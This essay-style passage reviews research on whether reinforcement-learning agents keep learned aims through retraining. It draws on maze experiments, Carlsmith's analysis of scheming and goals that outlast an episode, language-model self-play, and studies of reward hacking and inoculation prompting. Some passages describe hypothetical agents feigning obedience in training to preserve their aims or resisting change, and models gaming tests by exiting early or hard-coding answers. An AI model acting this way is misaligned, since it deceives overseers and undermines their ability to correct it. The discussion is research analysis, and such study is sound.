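As an invented example, suppose every latent variable starts at 0, τ is 0.5, and *S* treats all features equally without linking them. Training on a blue diamond raises its value to 2 by raising blue and diamond to 1 each. Training on a red cross afterwards does the same for red and cross, and leaves blue and diamond at 1. Both objects are now worth 2, so the agent is equally likely to choose either, although all its recent reward came from red crosses.

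If the first goal is a red diamond instead, the red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Training adds only the 1 point still missing, split equally between red and cross. Red rises to 1.5 and cross to 0.5, half of what cross would have reached without the first stage. The old red diamond is now worth 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, more than the new goal's 2. Real agents don't treat all features equally, but the example reproduces both the persistence and the blocking that Brown and Young observed.

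The explanation is the same as for the one-weight chess policy, whose habit of attacking exposed kings didn't change in games where the king was safe. Policy gradients mainly change behavior that affects the current reward, and other behavior stays the same unless it depends on the same weights.

Studies of much larger networks suggest something similar. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a network learns to imitate examples. When language and robot models reached the same performance on a new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier knowledge and abilities. Many policies can solve the new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one that behaves on it much like the original policy. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the advantage to training on the network's own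 current behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the network being trained regularly generated new examples to imitate. Both studies measured abilities rather than aims, so they suggest why old aims might survive but don't show that they do.

### How well the model predicts

*S*, τ and the starting value of *w* contain 57 adjustable numbers, and Brown and Young fitted one set of values to all 298 agents. The table gives the average prediction error, which is how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones.

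| Model | Fitted to and tested on all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents | Fitted to agents without a second object, tested on agents with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Considers only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

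The middle column of results is the hardest test of persistence, because the model had to predict the effect of a second stage without any examples of one. The predictions were much worse when they considered only the last stage, so the first stage clearly had a lasting effect. But the last stage alone still gave about three-fifths of the full model's improvement over equal probabilities.

Ignoring the order of the stages made little difference. Order did affect agents whose two goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young concede that it explains only a small part of the overall variation and that their model may not fully capture its effect. The results therefore give more support to the idea that training effects accumulate than to the idea that early training has an especially strong influence.

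### When the old preference has a cost

The 108 agents in the main analysis met only one object per maze. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross never saw a blue diamond during the second stage, so keeping the old preference did not reduce its reward. The experiment shows that a preference can survive later training that neither rewards nor penalizes it, which is much easier than surviving training that penalizes it.

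Brown and Young trained the other 190 agents with a distractor present in at least some of their training. This was a second object that earned no reward, so an agent that went to it wasted moves at a cost of 0.1 each. The simulated update then has an extra term. The latent variables change in proportion to

(1 − *p*_g) · *S*ᵀφ_g − *p*_d · *S*ᵀφ_d

where *p*_g and *p*_d are the probabilities of reaching the goal and the distractor. The second term reduces the value of the distractor's features, and it is larger the more often the agent goes there.

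Suppose the agent from the first invented example is trained to go to red crosses, with a blue diamond in every maze as a distractor. At first it goes to the blue diamond 79 per cent of the time, so training quickly lowers the value it gives to blue and to diamonds. When the updates stop, the blue diamond's value has fallen from 2 to about 0.07, and the agent goes to it in only 6 per cent of the mazes. Without the distractor in training, it would have chosen the red cross and the blue diamond equally often.

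Even then, some of the old preference remains. If the blue diamond is the only object in a maze, the model predicts that the agent will still reach it about 52 per cent of the time, down from 88. Training stops weakening the old preference once the agent rarely acts on it. A developer who saw the agent choose red crosses almost every time might wrongly conclude that it no longer had any preference for blue diamonds.

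The real distractor runs support the general form of the model. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained without distractors, it predicted the agents trained with them with an error of 0.154. Considering only the last training stage gave an error of 0.190, which suggests that earlier training still mattered in these runs too. But these errors combine results from many kinds of distractor, and Brown and Young left these agents out of their analysis of persistence. The most informative case would be an agent whose first goal becomes the distractor in the second stage, and an average over all the runs can't show how much of the old preference survives in that case.

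### Do early motives survive?

Ngo predicted that an agent with a long-reinforced motive to hoard resources would keep it through a short retraining as a chief executive. Brown and Young's results support part of this prediction, because their maze agents kept a preference from one stage of training through an equally long second stage. Ngo's chief executive would have to feign obedience to keep its motive, but the maze agents kept their preference because nothing in the second stage worked against it.

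Ngo's example is closer to the distractor runs, however, because the retraining is supposed to penalise hoarding. On Brown and Young's model, an agent that hoarded openly would lose much of its motive to hoard. The motive would be more likely to survive if the agent never had a chance to hoard during retraining, for instance because someone else controlled the company's money. The agent would then behave well without pretending, and the developers might discover the motive only after giving the agent a budget.

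The results don't support the idea that a motive lasts because it formed early. The two stages were equally long, whereas Ngo's agent trains far longer in its first stage than in its second. Brown and Young could test his idea more directly by making the first stage ten or a hundred times longer and seeing whether the old preference became harder to remove.

The results also do not show whether competition makes aims more durable, because the maze agents had no opponents. An agent in self-play might pursue the same aim against thousands of different opponents, so more of its behaviour could come to depend on that aim, making the aim harder to change. Or the agent might learn a separate response to each kind of opponent, with no common aim to preserve. Brown and Young used only one type of network, one training algorithm and a single run for each training history.

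People who expect only local behaviour can also explain much of this, since they predicted that old habits would survive if the new task rarely triggered them. The maze results count somewhat against the simplest version of their view. The agents followed their old preferences through unfamiliar mazes, and when choosing between two objects after only ever meeting one at a time, so they hadn't just memorised routes. The results fit better with shard theory, in which blue things and diamonds would each attract the agent to some degree. But both stages taught the agents to walk to objects, so an agent could act on its old preference using a skill it had just practised. The mazes didn't test whether an agent would find a new way to its first goal, such as pushing a block aside to reach a blue diamond behind it.

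## Whether training can make an agent care about what happens after the game

An agent could keep an aim through years of retraining and still care about it only until the final move of each game. If training scores each game separately, it gives the agent no reason to care about the next one. But whether games are scored separately in practice depends on details of the algorithm, and a designer can be wrong about them.

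### Two meanings of "episode"

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that the designer calls an episode, such as one game of chess, usually with a reward at the end. The incentivised episode is the span of time after an action over which training actually penalises the agent for neglecting consequences. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July, no change to the weights could have depended on anything later, so the incentivised episode could last six months at most and might be much shorter.

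In chess self-play, the game and the incentivised episode usually coincide, since the pieces go back to their starting squares after each game and the result changes only how probable that game's moves become. Elsewhere the incentivised episode can be shorter or longer than the one people name. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of its value, so in a long video game the incentivised episode may in effect end well before the match does. Carlsmith's example of a longer one is a language model, which predicts text one small piece at a time. The usual kind of network can reuse its work on one piece when it predicts later ones, so training also encourages it to prepare for those, even though someone might call each prediction an episode.

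Even when a designer has correctly identified the incentivised episode, an agent could learn goals that extend beyond it, because the episode limits only what training directly pushes for. In Carlsmith's example, developers train an agent to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes, but it could learn to want as many as possible over all time. If collecting coins now is also the best way to have many later, both goals lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward.

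The aims would lead to different behaviour if the agent could bury five coins now and dig up fifty next week. An agent with the unlimited aim would bury them and earn five fewer coins in the episode, and training would weaken whatever made it do so. But if the chance came up in only one episode in a thousand, the agent would earn an average of only 0.005 fewer coins per episode, and training might well leave the unlimited aim in place.

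Carlsmith adds that the unlimited aim might get more reward, if it is simpler and leaves the network more capacity for finding coins. He also points out that some people try to influence what happens a trillion years from now, even though evolution has been running for only a few billion years and so can't have selected anyone for effects that distant.

### One for today or ten for tomorrow

Another of Carlsmith's examples shows how easy it is to misjudge what training encourages. Each day, an agent can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. The designer calls each day an episode. Over 100 days, an agent that always takes earns 100, while one that always gives earns 990, because it gets nothing on the first day and 10 on each of the other 99.

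A plain policy gradient trains the agent to take, even though giving earns almost ten times as much, if each day's update uses only that day's reward. The agent takes with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), where *w* is its only weight. After taking, *w* changes by α(*R* − *b*)(1 − *p*), and after giving, by −α(*R* − *b*)*p*. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the baseline *b* is the expected reward, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5.

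| | If the agent takes | If the agent gives | Average change in *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| It received a gift | *R* = 11, *w* rises by 2.75α | *R* = 10, *w* falls by 2.25α | +0.25α |
| It received nothing | *R* = 1, *w* falls by 2.25α | *R* = 0, *w* rises by 2.75α | +0.25α |

A gift from yesterday raises today's reward whether the agent takes or gives, so its effects on the two actions cancel out on average. Only the 1 unit for taking affects the average change, which is α*p*(1 − *p*) however large the gift is.

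The result would change if the designer also counted rewards from later days, discounted by γ per day. A gift would then be worth 10γ, compared with 1 for taking, so training would favour giving whenever γ was above 0.1. This would be true even if the designer still called each day an episode.

A chess agent faces a similar choice if it can lose one game to make its opponent trust a bad opening, then exploit that trust to win later games. If each update uses only the result of the current game, the loss makes the moves that led to it less probable, and the later wins strengthen only the moves played in those later games.

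### How short-sighted learners came to cooperate

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested several learners on a dilemma of this kind. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting always pays a player more but both do better if both cooperate. Its opponent is its own previous action. The reward is

*R* = *I*(cooperated last time) − ½ · *I*(cooperates now) − ½

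where *I* is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Cooperating therefore costs ½ now and brings 1 at the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −½.

The agent couldn't observe its previous action, and its policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. The researchers set the discount to 0, so the learning algorithm counted only the current step's reward. They tested whether the agent would learn to defect, as a short-sighted learner should. With a plain policy gradient, it almost always did.

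The result was often different when they added population-based training, the kind of outer loop that selected the Capture the Flag agents. Many agents learned side by side. After every *T* steps, the program ranked them by their reward on the last of those steps, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varied how fast each agent learned. The agents were more likely to end up cooperating if the population was large and *T* was small. A large population is more likely to contain an exceptionally cooperative agent, and a small *T* gives the program more chances to copy it.

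One of two explanations Krueger and colleagues propose is that selection operates over a longer period than the inner learning algorithm, so it can favour agents whose earlier cooperation raised their later reward. To test this, they replaced the outer loop with a second policy gradient that maximised total reward over the last *T* steps. The agents then cooperated only if *T* was greater than 1.

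But with population-based training, agents cooperated even when *T* was 1. The second explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards. In an example from the paper, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns ½, so the program copies it over another agent. At the next step, the copy earns ½, but the original defector earns −½ because of its own previous defection. If we follow the same rules one step further, both defectors earn −½, and the program replaces one of them with a cooperator.

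This second effect can also occur without a population. Q-learning estimates the reward for each action and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. Here each action's estimate was the average of the rewards that followed it, and the learner chose at random a tenth of the time. If the learner had cooperated and defected equally often at the previous step, the average would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating. But a learner that mostly cooperates has usually cooperated at the previous step too, so its average for cooperating stays close to 0. When it defects several times in a row, its average for defecting falls.

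In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner cooperated most of the time, with both estimates at around −0.07. In the other 20 it learned to defect. Cooperation continued in longer runs of 50,000 steps. To get cooperation, the researchers had to give the learner an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous action to "cooperate". Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect.

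Theory also suggests that such cooperation is unstable. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners like this one in settings where rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its current action. They proved that if the learner's estimates become accurate and it stops choosing actions that look worse, it can settle only on a policy whose actions are the best available given that policy. Always giving fails this condition in Carlsmith's dilemma, because an agent that gives every day would get 11 by taking and only 10 by giving. The cooperating Q-learners are consistent with the theorem because they never settled on a policy. They kept exploring at the same rate, and their two estimates stayed almost equal.

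The agents in the population experiments cooperated even though their policies didn't represent the next step. Each policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting, so it couldn't rank outcomes. Selection over many episodes can therefore produce behaviour that brings later benefits without giving agents the goal of obtaining them.

### Selecting agents over many games

Developers who train a league of self-play agents and keep the best ones may create a similar incentive. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft and receive ordinary training as they play. The developers then keep the agent that does best in the final game. This would favour agents that sacrifice earlier games, for instance by practising openings that lose at first, if doing so improves their chances in the final one.

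Carlsmith thinks such selection may be much weaker than the pressure from gradient updates. Choosing one agent out of 1,000 is like halving the field about ten times, and it happens only once, while updates after the earlier games keep making losing moves less probable. Repeated selection, like that used for Capture the Flag, would exert more pressure than selecting once.

A sacrifice also helps only if something carries over to later games. In most board-game training, only the weights of the agent and its opponents carry over. An agent might influence these weights by how it plays, but AlphaZero trained on so many games that any single game could have had only a tiny effect.

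Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of an agent's cooperation goes to whichever agent comes next. This reduced cooperation nearly to the level of the plain learners, although ten agents with *T* = 1 still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. A league that keeps changing its pairings works similarly, because an agent that teaches an opponent a bad opening leaves much of the benefit to its rivals. But context swapping did not work in a simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training had made readers' interests shift faster.

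### Two sources of longer aims

Without an incentive across games, an agent could still acquire an aim that extends beyond the episode. Carlsmith discusses two ways this might happen.

The agent's aim might form without a time limit. An agent could naturally learn to want a maths problem solved, and even if it has only five minutes to work on the problem, it might still care afterwards whether anyone solves it. If it later came to understand that it was in training, it might do what training rewards in order to protect its aim, like Ngo's chief executive. Carlsmith also considers an agent that begins with a jumble of drives and, on reflection, settles on a long-term aim. He doubts that this is a good guide to what AI systems will do, since many people never reflect in this way and those who do often still choose short-term goals.

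Alternatively, training might give an agent a longer-term aim because an agent with such an aim would play along in this way and so earn more reward. This only works if the agent already understands its situation and training can reach the longer-term aim through small changes that each increase reward. Making an agent's curiosity extend slightly further into the future doesn't obviously give it a reason to play along. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future, and who seems unlikely to devote himself to the distant future instead because of any tiny change to the connections in his brain. Carlsmith doesn't rule this route out, because people have been wrong before about what small steps can achieve, for example in the evolution of eyes.

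A chess network that receives only board positions and a few facts about the state of play has no evident way to learn that it is in training. The more relevant possibility for such agents is that they form an aim with no time limit, and whether they do seems to depend on what the aim is. Once a game is over, nothing can change who won it, so an agent that wants to win the current game has nothing left to do, even if it has no concept of time or of an episode. Carlsmith similarly describes a model that wants its answer to be honest but doesn't care what the answer leads to. Gathering resources has no such natural end. The agents in Ngo's imagined worlds, which compete for food and territory, are therefore better candidates than AlphaZero for aims that outlast the game.

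Even if an agent learns a time limit, it may not be the one its designers intended. In a simulation, the agent might learn that it has 100 moves, and it is unclear how that limit would translate to a setting where time passes in hours and days. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes an agent more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode.

The main counterargument is that training penalises an agent for pursuing a longer-term aim whenever doing so lowers its reward. If the maths agent used its five minutes to write a letter urging future generations to solve the problem, it would score badly. Developers can also create such conflicts on purpose, for example by offering the coin-collecting agent more coins next week in exchange for some of today's and penalising it if it accepts. Carlsmith expects this to be most useful before the agent understands that it is in training. After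 that, an agent that wanted coins for all time might refuse the offer to avoid being changed.

Carlsmith also suspects that training on longer episodes makes longer-term aims somewhat more likely. An agent trained on month-long tasks would have more practice thinking about distant consequences, and he has a "very hazy" intuition that it would more readily extend its aims indefinitely. But even training on month-long episodes doesn't directly pressure an agent to care about the next century.

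### Learning when the game ends

Agents can learn to ignore what happens after the game ends. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple game in which an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump into a trap. The jump earns a reward of 1, but every further step in the trap gives a reward of -1. An agent that knows how much time is left can learn to wait until the last step and then jump. For an agent that doesn't know, the best policy is never to jump, unless the game lasts only one step.

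A simulated one-legged robot that earned reward for hopping forward behaved similarly. When its inputs included the remaining time, it learned to dive forward just before the 300-step limit. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. A policy for covering as much ground as possible over all time would have kept the robot upright, so the robot had learned a policy suited to the time limit. Robots without the remaining time in their inputs didn't learn to dive.

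The researchers could also make training look past the cut-off. In ordinary temporal-difference learning, the target for the critic's last prediction is just the final reward *r*, as if nothing could follow. Pardo and colleagues instead used

*r* + γ*V*(*s*′)

when the time limit had interrupted the robot, where *V*(*s*′) is the critic's own estimate of the reward it would have gone on to earn. They kept the target *r* for real endings such as a fall. With this change, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The designer's episode still ended after 200 steps, but the critic's estimate now stood in for the rewards that would have come later. Checkmate is a real ending, so there is nothing to add after it.

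The diving robot faced a conflict between present and future distance in every training episode, but in the gold-coin example such a conflict might hardly ever arise. Ordinary chess training is closer to the gold-coin case, because it rarely if ever offers a move that loses the current game and clearly helps the agent in the next one. Such training therefore puts little pressure on an agent either to care about later games or not to.

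### Shields after the monsters have gone

An agent that keeps behaving the same way after the usual end of its game may seem to care about what comes next. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, for example, agents trained on 25-step games were tested for 200 steps and kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone.

The agents played on a 14-by-14 grid that began with five monsters, five shields and five apples. They received the whole grid and the number of shields they held as input, but no clock. Several goals fitted the training games. At one extreme, an agent would always prefer shields to apples, and at the other it would do so only when monsters were present. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that the agents' behaviour in the longer tests fell somewhere between these extremes.

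None of this requires concern for the future. Unless an agent counted its own steps, step 150 would look like an early step without monsters, and the agent could respond to a nearby shield as it always had. An agent could hold at most ten shields, so one preparing for more monsters would have had no reason to seek an eleventh. Agents trained on longer, 100-step games collected shields no faster than a randomly moving agent once the monsters were gone. This also suggests a habit, because some experience of a world without monsters would correct a misplaced habit but wouldn't obviously remove a concern for the future.

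An agent can also hold on to something useful because it is rewarded for doing so. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb along a ladder to get a key. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Its reward came from a learned model that also rewarded promising positions. The agent could collect that reward repeatedly on the ladder, whereas completing the level would have ended the game and all further reward. The shield collectors, by contrast, were never rewarded for picking up a shield.

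An agent that cares about what happens after the game would have to show it through its choices during the game. On the last step of a 25-step game, an apple still earns a point, but a shield is useless unless the agent can keep it for another game. An agent that knows it is on the last step might take the apple when shields disappear at the end, but give up the apple for a shield when shields carry over. If training had never rewarded giving up the apple in that situation, a habit of collecting shields would not explain the choice.

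## Language models trained to win games

Most of the agents described so far started from random weights, so any aims they had came from training on their games. A language model first learns to predict a vast amount of human text, so before its first game it already has information about what winning is, how people bluff, and how cheats and rogue computers behave in stories. Game reward then adjusts existing dispositions. If the model later lies or grabs resources outside the game, the cause could be the reward, the text or both. Researchers can't tell which without comparing it with the same model before game training.

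Language models also make it much easier to test whether training on a game changes behavior outside it. After a model has played thousands of hands of poker, researchers can have it answer a customer or write software and see whether it does so any differently from before. They can't do this with AlphaZero, whose network can only evaluate positions and choose moves.

### What carries over from self-play

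In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which uses only three cards) and a simple negotiation game. On each turn the model wrote out its reasoning and then a move, and its only reward was the result of the game. The training program kept a separate baseline for each game and seat. Without these separate baselines, the models' written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and they output only moves such as "bet".

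With the separate baselines, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not yet tuned to follow instructions, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Models with more prior training gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a model already trained to reason through mathematics problems improved by 1.4.

Liu and colleagues also tested the small model on games it had never played, against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

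| Model | Wins at Snake | Wins at Pig Dice | Wins at Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before game training | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| After self-play on the three games | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Instruction-tuned model for comparison | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |

Better strategy alone cannot explain a jump from 0.2 to 99.8 per cent in a dice game, because too much depends on luck. The model was probably failing to produce valid moves at first. Ordinary instruction tuning gave most of the same improvement, so much of what the model learned from self-play may have been simply how to take part in a game.

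Some ways of reasoning carried over from games to mathematics. Liu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. Calculating expected values was more specific to games, appearing in 78 per cent of them and 28 per cent of the solutions.

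Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to favour the kind of reasoning that transfers. They were concerned that game results alone would strengthen rules such as "King beats Queen" as readily as general methods, so they had GPT-4 grade the reasoning. If *A* is the result of a game minus the baseline, training uses

*A* · φ + 0.2 · ψ

where φ, from 0 to 1, measures how abstract the reasoning was, and ψ, from −1 to 1, measures whether it deepened during the game. A lost game with φ = 0 and ψ = 1 gives +0.2, so training can strengthen what the model wrote in a game it lost. This is no longer training only to win.

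The model's score rose from 10 to 20 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent on AIME 2025. Each is a set of 30 competition problems, so the model solved three more in each. Results on such small sets are unstable. On a third competition set, Liu and colleagues reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6 per cent, but when Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL's code, the score fell from 50 per cent before training to 45 per cent after.

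In *GameSmith*, a language model wrote 26 new games, and a second model programmed each one again from its description to catch errors. Qwen3-4B-Base first learned to imitate a larger model playing these games, which raised its average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5 per cent. Self-play then added only 2.4 points. Imitating the larger model's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems worked almost as well as imitating its play, at 60.8 per cent. When the researchers removed the written reasoning and kept only the moves, the score fell to 28.8 per cent, far below the original 45.5, so the gains evidently came from imitating the reasoning.

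Greater variety also raised the average score, from 59.1 per cent with four families of games to 63.5 per cent with 23, with the amount of play held constant. This result concerns only general abilities. It does not show whether varied games strengthen general motives, as people who expect lasting aims predict. How researchers combine tasks also matters. In *GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on mathematics and three games averaged 57.4 per cent on general ability tests, up from 53.4, when each update used one task, but 53.0 when updates mixed the tasks.

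### Werewolves and villagers

Bluffing and persuasion matter more in social deduction games. In Werewolf, some players are secretly wolves, and the group repeatedly discusses and votes on whom to remove. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first rewarded a model only for winning or losing. The results were erratic, and in Werewolf the average reward climbed to about 0.88 out of 1 before falling to about 0.38.

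Training worked better when the model was rewarded for identifying hidden roles and for getting others to vote as it intended. One model controlled all the villagers, so this was not self-play in the strict sense. In the nine-player game, its win rate rose from about 10 per cent to about 95 per cent or more. When nine unfamiliar models each played the wolves for 100 games, the villagers won between 72 and 96 per cent of the games. Unlike KataGo's adversaries, none of those models had been trained to exploit their opponent's weaknesses, so the result shows only that the skill works against ordinary unfamiliar opponents.

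In a related game, Zhang and colleagues rewarded deception directly. The model played a character who knows who the wolf is and wants the others to vote for someone else, so it picked another player and tried to turn the vote against them. All five models got better at this, though some only slightly.

The main results of SPIRAL, STRATAGEM, *GameSmith*, GIFT and the social deduction experiments all measure ability. They do not test whether the models are honest or what they aim for outside the games. A high score at Truth and Deception shows only skill in that game. A model that has learned to persuade others to vote against an innocent player may be as truthful with a customer as it was before training.

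### Winning over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closer to measuring dispositions. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two versions of every message, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write the winning version. In the variant shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

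This resembles self-play, because the model competes with its own output. But the audience decides who wins, and no part of the reward depends on whether a message is true. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, then had GPT-4o check the messages for false claims.

| Task and model | Wins against its untrained version | Messages with false claims before | Messages with false claims after |
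|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's summary reports that a 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The table pairs each gain with the harm from the same run. The largest relative increase in harm was 188.6 per cent, for Qwen on social media, though more than 95 per cent of its posts still had no detected falsehood. Some of the falsehoods were small, such as a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article had said at least 78. Llama's posts became more truthful even as they won more often.

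The gains carried over from the simulation to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. The harms depended more on the audience. When El and Zou described audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased by an average of 18.0 and 19.3 per cent, respectively. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

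The models might have learned to aim at winning people over and to lie when it helps, or they might have learned only that concrete details are popular. One trained model described a protective case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A habit of adding vivid details would produce that sentence without any aim to persuade. El and Zou checked truthfulness only in the tasks they trained on, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether the dishonesty would spread to other tasks.

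### When cheating spreads

Research on reward hacking tests more directly whether behaviour learned in training spreads to other situations. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by writing a program that quits with a success signal before the tests can fail it. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to do this in the company's coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They had first seen it in models that learned to imitate insecure code and then began to express hostility towards people.

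Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. They built coding tasks with three known flaws. In one version, the instructions described the flaws but asked the models not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts describing the flaws.

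The models usually learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. Two runs of Olmo 7B, which differed only in their random seed, had average misconduct rates of 12.8 and 10.0 per cent across all tests. Most of this came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of cases in one run and 39 per cent in the other. These increases were not clearly significant, because a model trained on the same tasks without the flaws also became more prone to misconduct. The larger Olmo 32B showed a significant increase. GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat when it had both the articles and the instructions, but its misconduct rate fell.

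Other researchers found that cheating led to almost no other misconduct. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on more varied coding tasks, where the models found the flaws without articles or hints. Both learned to cheat often, and GPT-OSS would write "let's cheat" before doing so. Their misconduct rates still stayed near zero on the tests Anthropic had used, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. The cheating carried over to new coding tasks, but in less familiar settings the models often tried one exploit and gave up, or never looked for one. They seem to have learned a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, which is closer to the local view than to a general aim of scoring well.

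*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) used four artificial tasks with loopholes, such as a score that the model could edit. The exploits that models learned transferred to other tasks in what the paper calls "structured but limited ways". In several cases, they were harder to remove when a model had learned them by reinforcement learning than when it had imitated another model.

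### A new aim or a familiar character

When misconduct spreads, the model may have acquired a new aim, such as getting high scores by any means. It would then cheat, and look for new ways to cheat, wherever it could identify a score. But this aim would give it no reason to be hostile in a conversation that nobody scores.

The other explanation is that training on games brought out a character the model had already learned to imitate from human writing, which contains many villains and dishonest employees. If training rewards the model for acting like a cheater, the model may become more likely to act like that character in other situations. It might then express contempt for people, even though this brings no reward.

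A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the model's behaviour initially fits a malicious character with probability 2 per cent and a helpful one with probability 98 per cent. The malicious character cheats half the time and the helpful one only 1 per cent of the time. After an observed act of cheating, Bayes' rule gives the malicious character a probability of

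(0.02 × 0.5)/(0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.51

If the instructions permit cheating, the helpful character might cheat half the time as well. Cheating would then be no evidence of malice, and the probability would stay at 2 per cent. Training doesn't apply Bayes' rule, but it might have a similar effect, because it strengthens whichever dispositions make the rewarded text more likely.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report a result that is hard to explain by the model acquiring a new goal. They trained a model to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The examples contained nothing harmful and there was no score to exploit, but the model became more likely to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on a matching set of popular tastes did not have this effect. The replication by Golechha and colleagues also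 gives some evidence that text plays a role. Training Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B on the articles about cheating increased misconduct before any reinforcement learning began.

The character explanation is too flexible, because stories contain so many characters that someone could find one to match almost any result afterwards. It needs to predict when misconduct will spread and when it won't.

### Permission to cheat

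In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. If the model would otherwise have taken on a bad character to account for its behaviour, the instruction should make that unnecessary.

Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to each training example in three sets that normally cause emergent misalignment. When tested without that sentence, the models showed far less general misconduct than models trained on the unaltered examples, but they kept the narrow behaviour they were trained on, such as writing insecure code. For insecure code, a training prompt that described the hidden errors also reduced general misconduct. A similar prompt that didn't mention the errors did not, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

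They also first trained a model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Prompts using these invented associations could then inoculate that model, but not a model that had not learned them. An instruction seems to inoculate a model only if it already makes the model likely to behave in the relevant way.

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cheating. They trained Qwen 2 7B on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training instructions asked for hard-coding, the model later wrote more correct programs and cheated less. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. Small changes in wording could also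 matter. In an experiment on flattery, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right. Changing only its first word, from "Behave" to "Respond", made it much less effective.

Both papers trained models on fixed examples instead of rewarding the models' own attempts. The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Anthropic's experiment cut the misconduct that spread from reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent. Golechha and colleagues tried six instructions with Olmo 7B, and the model learned to cheat under all of them. On two of their tests, misconduct was highest with inoculation prompts. They describe their results as less clear than Anthropic's.

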